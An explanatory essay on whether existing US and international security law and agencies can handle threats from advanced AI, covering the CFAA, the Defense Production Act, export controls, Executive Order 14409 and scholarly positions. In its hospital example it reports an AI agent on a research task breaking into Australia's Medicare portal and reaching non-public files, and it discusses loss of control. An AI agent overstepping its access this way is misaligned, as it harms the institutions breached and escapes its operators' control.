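# Can existing national security law and institutions handle threats from advanced AI?

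## What existing structures consist of, and what it means for them to handle a threat

National security law is the body of rules under which a state protects itself against serious threats such as espionage, terrorism, sabotage and war. Agencies that gather intelligence, investigate crimes and manage emergencies carry it out, and international rules bind states in their dealings with each other. Nearly all of it is older than modern AI. In the US, Congress first passed the main hacking law in 1984, and the main law for directing industry in a crisis dates from the Korean War. "Existing structures" here means the laws, powers, agencies and international rules that states had for security threats before they wrote any for advanced AI.

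Advanced AI here includes two overlapping kinds of system. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI agents carry out tasks over many steps by using computers and other tools themselves. People disagree about whether existing structures can handle threats from these systems, partly because "handle" can mean several things. US law matters most here because most companies that build frontier models are American.

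### The layers

Criminal law forbids certain conduct and punishes the people who engage in it. The central US statute for computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers breaking into computers, damaging them and using them for fraud or extortion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes it as filling "cracks and gaps" between other federal criminal laws, so it is not a complete code of computer crime. Like most crimes, CFAA offenses have a mental element, so a prosecutor must prove something about the accused's state of mind as well as the act. Every offense in section 1030 requires that somebody acted knowingly or with intent.

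Civil liability lets injured people sue for compensation. Intent often matters less than in criminal law, since a person or company can owe damages for carelessness. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets victims sue violators, but not for negligent software design. Those victims must instead sue under general negligence or product liability law.

The executive also has powers over trade and industry. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president subsidize production, demand information from companies and make them put government orders first. Export control law requires licenses to send certain goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign persons, including those in the United States. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, lets the president block dealings with foreign parties after declaring an emergency. Some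 of these are emergency powers, which let the government act quickly and with fewer procedural steps than usual once someone declares or finds a grave threat.

The powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) can be used for a wide range of purposes. Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense", according to the Institute for Law & AI's memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. In October 2026 the Trump administration used the act to put $42 million into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, as Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes. But the act has had an expiry clause from the start, so most of it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains.

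Intelligence and emergency agencies monitor threats and respond to them. In the United States, the Secret Service and the FBI investigate computer crime, and the FBI leads when espionage is involved. Other agencies spy on foreign states or help power grid operators and hospitals defend themselves. Much of what these agencies know about attacks comes from private companies, which share information more readily when the law protects them from being sued for it. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps that protection in force only until December 11, 2026, and that banks and utilities want Congress to extend it to 2035.

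During armed conflict, the law of war requires armed forces to distinguish fighters and military targets from civilians, and forbids them from causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Article 36 of a 1977 treaty also requires member states, even in peacetime, to check that a new weapon would be lawful to use before they deploy it. The legal scholar Ebrahim Afsah argues that this check has to be continuous for a weapon that relies on AI, because the software keeps changing (Afsah (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security*).

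Outside war, international law forbids states to use force against each other, allows self-defense against an armed attack, and holds each state responsible for conduct that counts as its own. Deciding whether conduct counts as a state's own is called attribution. The word also means finding out who did something, and both are hard for cyber operations. These rules are backed by deterrence, the expectation that an attacker will suffer for an attack whatever a court might decide.

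### Rule, authority and capacity

A structure needs three things to handle a threat. The first is a rule that covers the conduct. The second is authority, meaning that someone has the legal power to act and that this power extends to the person or company involved. The third is the capacity to use that authority in time, which requires staff, technical skill, money, and above all information.

People in this debate switch between claims about rules and claims about capacity without noticing. One side points out that hacking is already illegal. The other replies that officials have little idea what the AI companies are about to release, which could be true even though hacking is illegal.

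Suppose a company has trained a model that is very good at finding ways into hospital software, and plans to release it next week. Breaking into that software is a crime with or without the model. It is far less clear whether anyone can make the company delay the release. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, whether the president could require companies to submit models for vetting is hard to assess without knowing how the administration reads the law. Capacity looks even worse. According to the same article, companies increasingly understand what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that must defend against misuse have any real chance to prepare. So existing law covers this threat, but institutions may lack the authority and capacity to handle it.

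Authority is also limited by whom it reaches. A power over American companies does not extend to a foreign developer with no American business. It may also do little about model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once strangers have downloaded them, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. LawAI notes that US export rules generally do not apply to software that its makers have already published openly.

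The shortage of capacity is in some ways new. When physicists discovered fission, governments did the major work and employed the people who understood it. The historian Philip Zelikow told the Hoover Institution around the start of 2025 that with AI "the big skills are in the private sector", and that the government has to find a way to use them. A 2026 briefing for policymakers, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, treats government capacity as the basis for all its other recommendations. Officials who cannot evaluate an AI system or interpret a company's technical claims will depend on outsiders to do it for them, and a legal power to demand test results is of little use to an office where nobody can understand them.

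### Four classes of threat

The same briefing suggests that anyone proposing a policy should have to say which kind of risk worries them (accident, deliberate misuse or loss of control) and whom they regard as the actor (a human, a human working with AI, or an AI system on its own). For legal purposes, it helps to split misuse by whether a state or a criminal commits it, because different rules apply even when the act is the same. This gives four classes of risk: accident, state misuse, criminal misuse and loss of control.

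Misuse by individuals and groups covers fraud, extortion by gangs, and attempts by terrorists to get help with a pathogen. AI mostly gives such people speed and skill that they lacked. The Federation of American Scientists notes that AI reduces the time, cost and expertise needed for a sophisticated cyberattack.

Hostile use by states differs in scale, in who can be held accountable, and in where the AI comes from. Zelikow said in the Hoover Institution interview that an adversary might build its own models from data no private company uses, such as satellite telemetry, to do things no private company wants done. Safety tests on commercial products would reveal nothing about those models.

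A third class consists of AI agents that are given an ordinary task and cause unintended harm while carrying it out. This was hypothetical until recently, but in 2026 agents broke into real organizations' systems.

The fourth and last class covers superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. People might lose control of a system well short of superintelligence. Loss of control differs from the third class in how hard it is to recover. If an agent damages a database but its operator can still switch it off and repair the damage, that is an accident. Experts disagree about how likely the fourth class is and how soon it could occur. Zelikow, who wrote a report on AI threats with several colleagues, said that the group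 did not know who was right and that a government should therefore prepare to find out.

These classes of threat overlap. A state can hire a criminal gang, and a criminal can lose control of an AI agent. But the law still has to handle each class differently, as one example shows.

### One hospital network, three intruders

A break-in that disables a hospital network affects patients in much the same way whoever is behind it. After a cybersecurity incident in October 2026, the University of New Mexico Health System sent ambulances elsewhere, told people to stay away from its main hospital and canceled appointments at more than 30 clinics, according to the Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Recovery can be slow. Ten facilities at another health system, AnMed, were still shut a week after an attack that summer, according to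 Hughes's *10 AnMed facilities remain closed a week after cyberattack* (2026).

In the first version, a criminal uses an AI agent to find a weak point, locks the hospital's records and demands a ransom. The rule is clear, because the CFAA covers extortion and intentional damage whatever tool the intruder used. Intentional damage that impairs medical care carries up to ten years in prison for a first offense, and a culprit who knowingly or recklessly causes a death can get life. The FBI and the Secret Service have authority to investigate, but if the criminal lives abroad, they need another government's help to make an arrest. The statute also gives them no obvious power over the company whose model the criminal used. Investigators have the capacity to handle one such case, but it is unclear whether they could cope if AI let the same criminal attack five hundred hospitals.

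If a foreign intelligence service is behind the same break-in, the CFAA still applies, because its exception for intelligence work covers only American agencies. Prosecutors can charge the officers responsible, but those officers will probably never see a US courtroom. International law also applies, and how it treats the break-in depends on what the intruders did. States have long tolerated a good deal of spying, so shutting down intensive care so that people die comes much closer to a use of force than copying patient records does, though where the line runs is contested. The president has more authority here than against a lone criminal, from sanctions up to military self-defense if the attack is grave enough. All of these responses depend on establishing who carried out the break-in, whether that person's conduct was the state's own, and whether the evidence is good enough to act on against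 a country that can retaliate.

In the third version, nobody intends any harm. A company asks its AI agent to compile figures on hospital waiting times. The agent finds a flaw that lets it past a login page, and it corrupts the scheduling system while collecting the data. Something close to the first half of this has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into Australia's Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files as well as public ones.

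Even the first question is hard in this version. The CFAA's damage offenses require that someone intentionally accessed the computer or knowingly sent the harmful code or command. The employee who typed the request did neither, and the engineers who built the agent may never have heard of the hospital. The statute's definition of "person" includes individuals, companies and governments but doesn't mention software. Perhaps a prosecutor could show that the company knew its agents tended to do this and ran them anyway, but that sounds like recklessness, which is not obviously the same as intentional access. The hospital may have a better chance with an ordinary negligence suit. It is also unclear who has authority to make the company switch off the agent in the meantime.

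Capacity in such a case depends heavily on the company, which may be the only party that knows what happened. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Australian officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. The government seems to have been slow too, since emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) revealed delays in Canberra.

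### Before the harm and after it

The fourth class has no counterpart in this example because of timing. Criminal law and civil liability mostly apply after harm has occurred, by punishing the culprit or compensating the victim. They also prevent some harm by deterring people who expect prison or large damages. The CFAA covers attempts and conspiracies too, so investigators can act before the records are gone. Under licensing, by contrast, an activity may not start until an official has approved it. Export licenses work this way, and Article 36 weapons reviews are similar, except that the state reviews its own weapons.

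Rules that apply afterwards leave harmless projects alone, and they don't require anyone to predict which AI system will turn out to be dangerous. But they depend on finding a culprit who minds the penalty. The criminal in the hospital example may well fear prison. The foreign intelligence officer has little reason to fear it, though that officer's government may fear sanctions or retaliation. A fine can't deter an AI agent directly and can only work by making the company that runs it more careful. Compensation is limited by how much money the defendant has.

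Preventive rules avoid these problems but have others. They burden many projects that would have harmed nobody, and they require officials to recognize the danger in advance. This is hard for AI because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, current tests often fail to capture how a system will behave in adversarial or high-stakes conditions. Zelikow and colleagues wanted to avoid mandates that ban research, which they thought would probably be futile. They proposed that the government itself study the worst things an adversary could do with frontier AI and develop countermeasures. This is also prevention, but it relies far more on the government's capacity than on rules.

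Loss of control makes early action much more important. If regaining control is very difficult or impossible, a trial afterwards does little good, so effective measures have to be in place beforehand or work within the first hours.

There are three positions in the field. The first, which Afsah reaches, is that existing rules already cover most threats from AI. The second is that governments can adapt existing powers to deal with much of what the rules leave open. LawAI catalogs those powers but concedes that a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly require new legislation. The third is that neither the rules nor the powers cover superintelligence and loss of control, because both depend on there being a human whom the law can reach and enough time to reach them.

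## The case that existing rules already cover most threats

Afsah makes the fullest case for the first position in a 2022 book chapter. Afsah expects AI to transform how states fight, spy and compete, but concludes that much of this change will fall under an existing framework that is "sufficiently adaptable and broadly adequate". Afsah accepts that AI may cause large shifts in weapons and in the balance of power, but denies that these shifts require a new body of law. Most of the relevant rules, like the ban on extortion, concern what people do to each other and don't mention the tools they use.

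### The precedents of cyberspace and the submarine

Afsah's main evidence is that lawyers have already applied existing law to another new technology, the internet. Many of its early enthusiasts thought of it as a separate place where territorial governments had no authority and users would make their own norms. As the internet became important, governments asserted jurisdiction over it, and armed forces began to treat it as a domain of operations alongside land, sea, air and space. Lawyers then had to work out how the old rules on armed attack, self-defense and proportionality applied to an operation that consisted of code. Afsah writes that after "a period of initial confusion" they found the traditional concepts "quite adequate".

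Afsah takes an older precedent, the submarine, from the Israeli international lawyer Yoram Dinstein. When submarines appeared in the First World War, there were frantic calls for new international regulation, but by Dinstein's account states settled for restating that submarines had to obey the existing rules. Dinstein thought that cyber warfare was creating the same "misleading impression" of a coming legal upheaval, and that any treaty on it would be equally bland.

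Afsah's footnote for this passage mistakenly cites an article by Robert Chesney on US domestic law. The passage comes from Dinstein (2013), *Cyber War and International Law*, the closing remarks of a conference at the US Naval War College. Dinstein began by complaining that the participants had mastered the vocabulary of "cyber" but were stuck on the concept of "war", which to Dinstein obviously meant armed conflict. Dinstein made the submarine comparison while annoyed that colleagues were letting a new technology unsettle old definitions. The comparison also concerned the law of armed conflict, which is only one of the structures that a government would use against threats from AI.

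The military lawyer Solis (2014), in *Cyber Warfare*, gives the correct reference and adds Hannibal's elephants to the list of weapons that seemed to demand new law. Solis also makes a more direct argument, based on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court wrote that the relevant rules apply to "any use of force, regardless of the weapons employed". If that is right, nobody has to show that a cyberattack or an AI system resembles an earlier weapon before the rules apply to it.

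Governments have mostly accepted that existing law covers cyber operations. The US Department of Defense's *Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of its manual on the law of war, quotes an official statement that long-standing norms apply equally in cyberspace, though they may need clarification in certain areas because of its unique aspects. Schmitt's *Law of Cyber Warfare* reports that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, the best-known study of the subject, agreed unanimously that existing law applied. In his speech *Israel's Perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, Schöndorf, an Israeli deputy attorney general, took the same view and attributed it to the vast majority of states. But he also stressed that it remains unclear how to identify and apply the relevant rules, because cyberspace differs so much from traditional domains.

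Lawyers can agree that a rule applies while disagreeing about what it requires, so this agreement is narrower than it looks. Afsah cites Solis's textbook to argue that technologies and strategies are changing while the law is not. But in the 2014 article, Solis lists the laws of armed conflict among the things evolving too fast to keep up with. Solis also says that the law lacks norms specific to cyber operations, and that there had been "scant demonstration" of traditional concepts at work because cyber warfare had been so rare. Afek, writing as an Israeli colonel in *Breaking the Rules and Changing the Game*, thinks the laws of war are struggling to keep pace and need updating. The cyberspace precedent is good evidence that lawyers can classify new operations using old concepts, but much weaker evidence that the old rules restrained anyone.

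Another problem with applying the precedent to AI is that people don't picture AI as a place. Afsah suggests that the old concepts may have worked for the internet because people pictured it as one, and the law already had ways of dealing with places. Afsah also describes the internet as a way to move data and AI as a way to make sense of it, and concedes that the law of cyber warfare doesn't fully cover the challenges AI poses. The chapter therefore discusses AI separately, under six headings.

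### Afsah's six implications

The six are doomsday scenarios, autonomous weapons, existing military capabilities, reconnaissance, foreign relations and economics.

The argument is strongest for military capabilities that already exist. Armed forces have used remotely piloted craft since the 1920s, and some drones are hard to separate clearly from the self-guided missiles that the law has long dealt with. The big change is that relatively poor countries can now afford precision weapons, as the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh showed. AI seems to have played little part in that war, but Afsah expects it to make cheap drones far more powerful, to the point where swarms of them threaten aircraft carriers. That would be a major military change, but an officer who orders a drone strike would still have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, under the same rule as before.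 Afsah also argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because humans design and deploy them and are responsible for how they are used.

Existing rules fit reconnaissance less well. States have long been able to collect more video and intercepted conversation than they could use, because somebody had to watch or listen to it. AI largely removes that limit. Afsah notes that this raises questions about privacy, territorial integrity and the rules on choosing targets, but doesn't work through them, and they may be harder than the questions about drones. A privacy rule can work fairly well for decades partly because watching everybody would cost too much. Once surveillance becomes cheap, the rule protects people much less, even though it still covers the same conduct.

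Afsah's discussion of foreign relations covers forged video, automated propaganda aimed at another country's population, and the impersonation of officials. Afsah endorses the view that deepfakes mostly make existing problems worse, and that the remedy is to strengthen the schools, newspapers and election systems that help people establish what is true. That may well be correct, but a proposal to strengthen institutions does little to show that the present rules are adequate.

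The economic implications are mass unemployment, which could destabilize countries, and the chance that a small state with a lead in AI gains disproportionate military power. Afsah calls for "proactive regulation" to manage the disruption, so even this chapter leaves room for new rules, at least ordinary economic ones.

Afsah's discussion of doomsday scenarios starts from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People could respond by making AI safe or by not building dangerous AI at all, but Afsah thinks competition between states and companies rules out the second option. Afsah never argues that existing law covers this danger, so the worst threat is an exception to the claim that existing rules cover most threats. The chapter describes superintelligence as remote,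 but also as something that "may quickly threaten human existence". It concludes that the danger is "real but perhaps overdrawn" and should not distract lawyers from more mundane systems.

### Reasons to prefer old rules even if they are imperfect

Someone could doubt that the existing rules are especially good and still prefer them to the realistic alternatives.

New treaties are unlikely. Afsah doesn't expect states to give up a potential advantage in a fast-moving field when they can't be sure their rivals will do the same. *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, an article on the law of armed conflict (LOAC), notes that states have often produced and used new weapons despite attempts to regulate them, especially very effective ones. New domestic laws also tend not to cover the armed forces. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on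 defense* reports that the most wide-ranging civil regulations on AI specifically exclude military uses. Older law therefore still has to govern much of what soldiers do with AI, even where legislators have written new law for it.

New rules that describe a particular technology can also become obsolete within a few years. Laws against fraud avoid this problem because they don't describe a technology. The gap in existing law may also be smaller than legislators think. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law*, a white paper for companies, argues that a significant number of US national security laws already apply to AI, including AI in weapons, critical infrastructure and social media feeds.

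The third reason, which comes from the law professor Calo (2017) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is that officials who worry too much about an AI apocalypse will neglect harms that are already occurring, such as unfair decisions by algorithms. Calo argued that funders might neglect research on these harms too, and called the result an "AI Policy Winter", a term borrowed from the information scientist Solon Barocas. Afsah uses this argument to justify moving on from superintelligence after a few pages.

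The strength of this opportunity-cost argument depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Calo found it convincing that there was "simply no path" to machines that rival humans across all domains, repeated a computer scientist's remark that robots were about as smart as insects, and took the mainstream view to be that machines capable of intending harm were hundreds of years away. Frontier models have since made those estimates untenable. Without them, the same argument applies to work on algorithmic bias, which takes time away from work on loss of control. Calo did allow for this in principle, conceding that even a remote chance of disaster warranted "some attention" and that how much was a difficult policy question.

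A more recent version of the argument relies less on forecasts. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, responded that such language distorts how people understand computer systems, misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. Sinha counts roughly one wave of safety panic a year since 2023. This is a reasonable warning about rhetoric, but it doesn't establish whether the danger is real, since people can describe a real danger in silly terms.

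### AI as normal technology

The most developed modern argument for relying on existing institutions comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they proposed that people should think about AI as they think about electricity or the internet. They accept that a normal technology can transform the world, but they reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

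*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes the causal steps between a new AI capability and its effects on society. A company first develops the capability, then builds it into a product. Users have to learn what the product is good for, and then organizations and sometimes laws have to change before the effects are large. Each step takes time, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to intervene between a laboratory breakthrough and its consequences. Policymakers should therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve and more about how people use them.

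Narayanan and Kapoor give medicine as one example. Surveys find that most American doctors use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. These rules and institutions long predate chatbots, and they constrain AI without legislatures having had to foresee it.

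On safety, they argue that people can keep AI systems under control without scientific breakthroughs, and without first making sure that the systems have the right goals (alignment). For harms that nobody can predict, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb damage and adapt. A review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that they oppose aggressive safety legislation, such as the California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but leave room for laws on present harms like deepfakes. They think that rules made today for superintelligence would turn out to target the wrong thing.

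*AI is not normal technology* disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts are gradual. The objection seems right. Electricity also spread slowly, but electric motors, unlike some AI systems, could not find their own way around security controls.

Slow adoption is less reassuring for national security, because it protects people mainly from the harms of adoption itself. A hospital that takes ten years to bring AI into its wards will spare its patients some bad diagnoses, but the delay won't protect them from a criminal who already uses AI and isn't held back by concerns about liability. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that attackers face bottlenecks too and that defenders can use the same tools. But existing law can't ensure that defenders get those tools in time, because that depends on their capacity.

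Their later statements have shifted somewhat on the two points that matter most here. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In the guide, from September 2025, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that the framework was correct "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurred. Narayanan was still arguing for the framework in October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

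The case also depends on how well prepared existing institutions are. In slides on *AI as Normal Technology* for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan was fairly relaxed about catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organization with a different emphasis. They still regard institutions as an important source of stability and expect human and organizational change to set the pace, but they now write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change" and that resilience is the most neglected defense. People who hold this view can consistently oppose a licensing law for frontier models, but they can hardly claim that existing structures are adequate as they stand.

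### Executive Order 14409

President Trump adopted much of the first position on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order creates no new crimes. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion (the CFAA) and wire fraud, along with any other applicable criminal law, against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. This puts Afsah's argument into practice and has the same limits, since it offers little help when an AI agent breaks into a computer without a criminal directing it.

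Section 3 covers models before their release. Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Those 30 days are therefore not necessarily the last month before public release. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not qualify.

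The president also specified, in the last clause of section 3, that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits how officials may read section 3 but does not repeal anything, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give to agencies. An official who wanted to stop a release would therefore need authority from outside section 3.

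Much of the rest of the order is about capacity. Section 2 calls for stronger defenses for government networks, more hiring of cybersecurity specialists, and better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The administration was content with the existing rules but evidently thought the means of applying them were inadequate.

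### Testing the argument

The first position is mainly a claim about rules, and the history of submarine warfare shows that rules alone can achieve little. In a 1936 protocol, states confirmed that a submarine, like a surface ship, generally had to get a merchant vessel's crew and passengers to safety before sinking it. Within a few years, German and American submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the US Navy had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific. Dinstein was right that existing law covered submarines, but the law failed because the belligerents thought they had more to gain by ignoring it and nobody could make them stop.

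Afsah recognizes that law must do more than classify conduct, and writes that it stores a society's values, guides procedure, and establishes authority, mandates and oversight. Most of the difficulty with frontier AI lies in the last of these functions, yet Afsah never works out which official could compel which company to do what. Executive Order 14409 leaves the same gap, since it provides no penalty for developers that decline to take part in the voluntary framework.

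Defenders of existing rules have a good answer to the objection that agencies lack capacity. New rules would need the same scarce people to enforce them, so a staff shortage is no argument for adopting them. Money for evaluators and investigators might do more good than a licensing law, and Congress could provide it without settling the arguments about superintelligence. This answer is weaker against the objection that agencies lack authority, because defenders would have to show that an older statute already lets an official delay a dangerous release.

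The case is harder to make for superintelligence. Afsah set it aside because the danger seemed remote. The judgment that the danger is "perhaps overdrawn" appeared in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it rested on the belief that even human-level AI was "largely aspirational". If that belief was wrong, Afsah's reason for setting superintelligence aside fails, though the conclusion about drones and forged videos still stands.

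Defenders of existing rules can still argue that rules written now would be mistargeted, and that an international ban would probably fail whether or not the danger is close. This has some force against detailed technical requirements. It has less against general powers to demand information from a developer or to halt a model, since those don't require anyone to guess what a future system will look like. Waiting also makes sense only if there will be enough time to act once the danger is clear. There might not be enough time in the case of recursive self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as an exception to their own thesis.

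## The case for adapting the powers governments already hold

Congress has often given officials a broad power and left them to decide when to use it. People who favor adapting existing powers think this discretion matters more than whether a statute mentions AI. The Defense Production Act (DPA), for example, lets the president direct industry in ways "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". On this view, the government needs no separate statute about AI models, so long as a court accepts that the models affect national defense. Afsah left open which official could compel which company to do what, and this argument addresses that question.

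LawAI's 2024 memo is the fullest inventory of such powers. LawAI imagined a system in which the government tracks and licenses both the hardware for frontier AI and the training of frontier models, and also licenses the models' release. It then looked for existing authorities that could supply parts of this system and ranked them by likely usefulness, deliberately including some that a court might well reject. Its short answer to whether existing powers could supply the whole system was "no", and it thought a president should hardly ever create a licensing program on that scale without new legislation from Congress. The middle position, at least in LawAI's version, is that existing powers can supply some useful pieces in the meantime.

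The DPA ranks first and export control law second. The government has since used export control law against AI models themselves. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026.

### Demanding information from developers

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey industries that matter for defense. According to LawAI, the department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

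President Biden used the section much more ambitiously in October 2023, when he issued Executive Order 14110. It directed Commerce to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a powerful general model that could also do serious harm. Companies had to report how they trained the model and secured the training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and how the model performed in red-teaming, where testers try to make it do dangerous things. Commerce said it had begun collecting this information by late January 2024.

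Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists doubted that the act allowed this. They argued that it exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI found both arguments legally dubious. The emergency argument looks weak, because the DPA doesn't currently require the president to declare an emergency first. The production argument is stronger. Section 705 covers information that the president needs to enforce or administer the act, and a critic could say that a model's score on a bioweapons test has little to do with administering a law about industrial supply. The government's best reply is probably that Congress has defined "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and that officials can't plan for either without knowing what the models can do.

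LawAI worried more about how unusual the order was. Earlier surveys recorded the state of an industry at one moment, whereas the order required AI companies to keep reporting indefinitely. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the ordinary surveys, saying that in peacetime they would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers.

Nobody had sued over the order by the time LawAI wrote, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Section 705 remains, so a later president could restore the reporting duty with another order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, adds that Biden's use of the DPA makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the law doesn't cover AI at all.

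### What Title I can compel

Title I of the DPA contains much stronger powers, and Rozenshtein distinguishes two of them. One lets the government have its orders filled first, but only for the same product other customers get. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and few people dispute their authority to do so.

The other power lets the president make a company accept a contract in the first place, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defense. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, describes this broad wording as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". During the Korean War, the government used the power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. Presidents have rarely used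 it since. LawAI says no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, but Rozenshtein counts orders that redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic as uses of it.

LawAI suggests two ways to turn Title I of the Defense Production Act into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet safety conditions, or it could order companies that don't meet them to put other work ahead of dangerous models. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the act and thinks it unlikely. Even in the pandemic, the government mainly used Title I to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine ingredients, the kind of purpose Congress wrote it for.

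The government must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before it controls how the material is distributed in the civilian market. Advanced chips could plausibly meet that test. A trained model is harder to describe as scarce, since its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Any licensing system built on Title I would therefore work better for hardware than for existing models.

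A less dramatic use that seems more realistic is for the government to claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. It could use that access to run its own tests, for example, or to look for flaws in hospital software before criminals find them. This would add to the government's capacity without requiring anyone to stop their work.

It is unsettled how far Title I goes beyond a company's existing products. Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA to override Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed they can make a company accept orders for things it doesn't normally make. Baker replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that, and it didn't. The regulations partly support Baker, because they let a company reject a priority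 order for an item it doesn't supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise.

This distinction is hard to apply to AI. If a company supplies the same weights under looser contract terms, the government can argue that it is buying the same product. A retrained model seems more like a new product, but the government could argue that the statute covers retraining because its definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

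The same reasoning suggests that Title I is a poor tool for making models safer. To get a developer to train in stronger safeguards, an official would have to ask for a retrained model, where the government's case is weaker. The priority power would not help an official who wanted a developer to withhold a model, because the official would not be ordering a product. The official would have to rely on reading the power to allocate services as a power to keep them off the market.

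### Money, agreements and people

The rest of the DPA relies more on persuasion than on orders. Title III lets the president offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments, and the government could attach safety or reporting conditions to the money. The government's influence would depend on how much money Congress provides and whether developers want it.

Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. LawAI thinks fear of such suits has kept AI developers from cooperating on safety. Under an approved agreement, they could share information about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research, or agree on how fast to build larger models. LawAI calls the possible result a "voluntary pseudo-licensing regime". The arrangement would need every important developer to join, and a company that expected to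 lead the field would have the least reason to do so.

Two other sections could help with the shortage of skilled people. One lets agency heads hire outside the normal civil service rules and pay more, and the other lets them train a reserve of outside executives to call on in an emergency. No reserve units are active now, and the program has been underfunded and mismanaged since the Cold War.

### The DPA's renewal

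When LawAI wrote its memo, most of the DPA was due to expire in September 2025. Those provisions lapsed in October and November of that year, before Congress revived them until September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of a stopgap funding act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends them to December 11, 2026. The funding act became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Unless Congress acts again by December 11, the president will lose most of the DPA's powers, including those in Title I.

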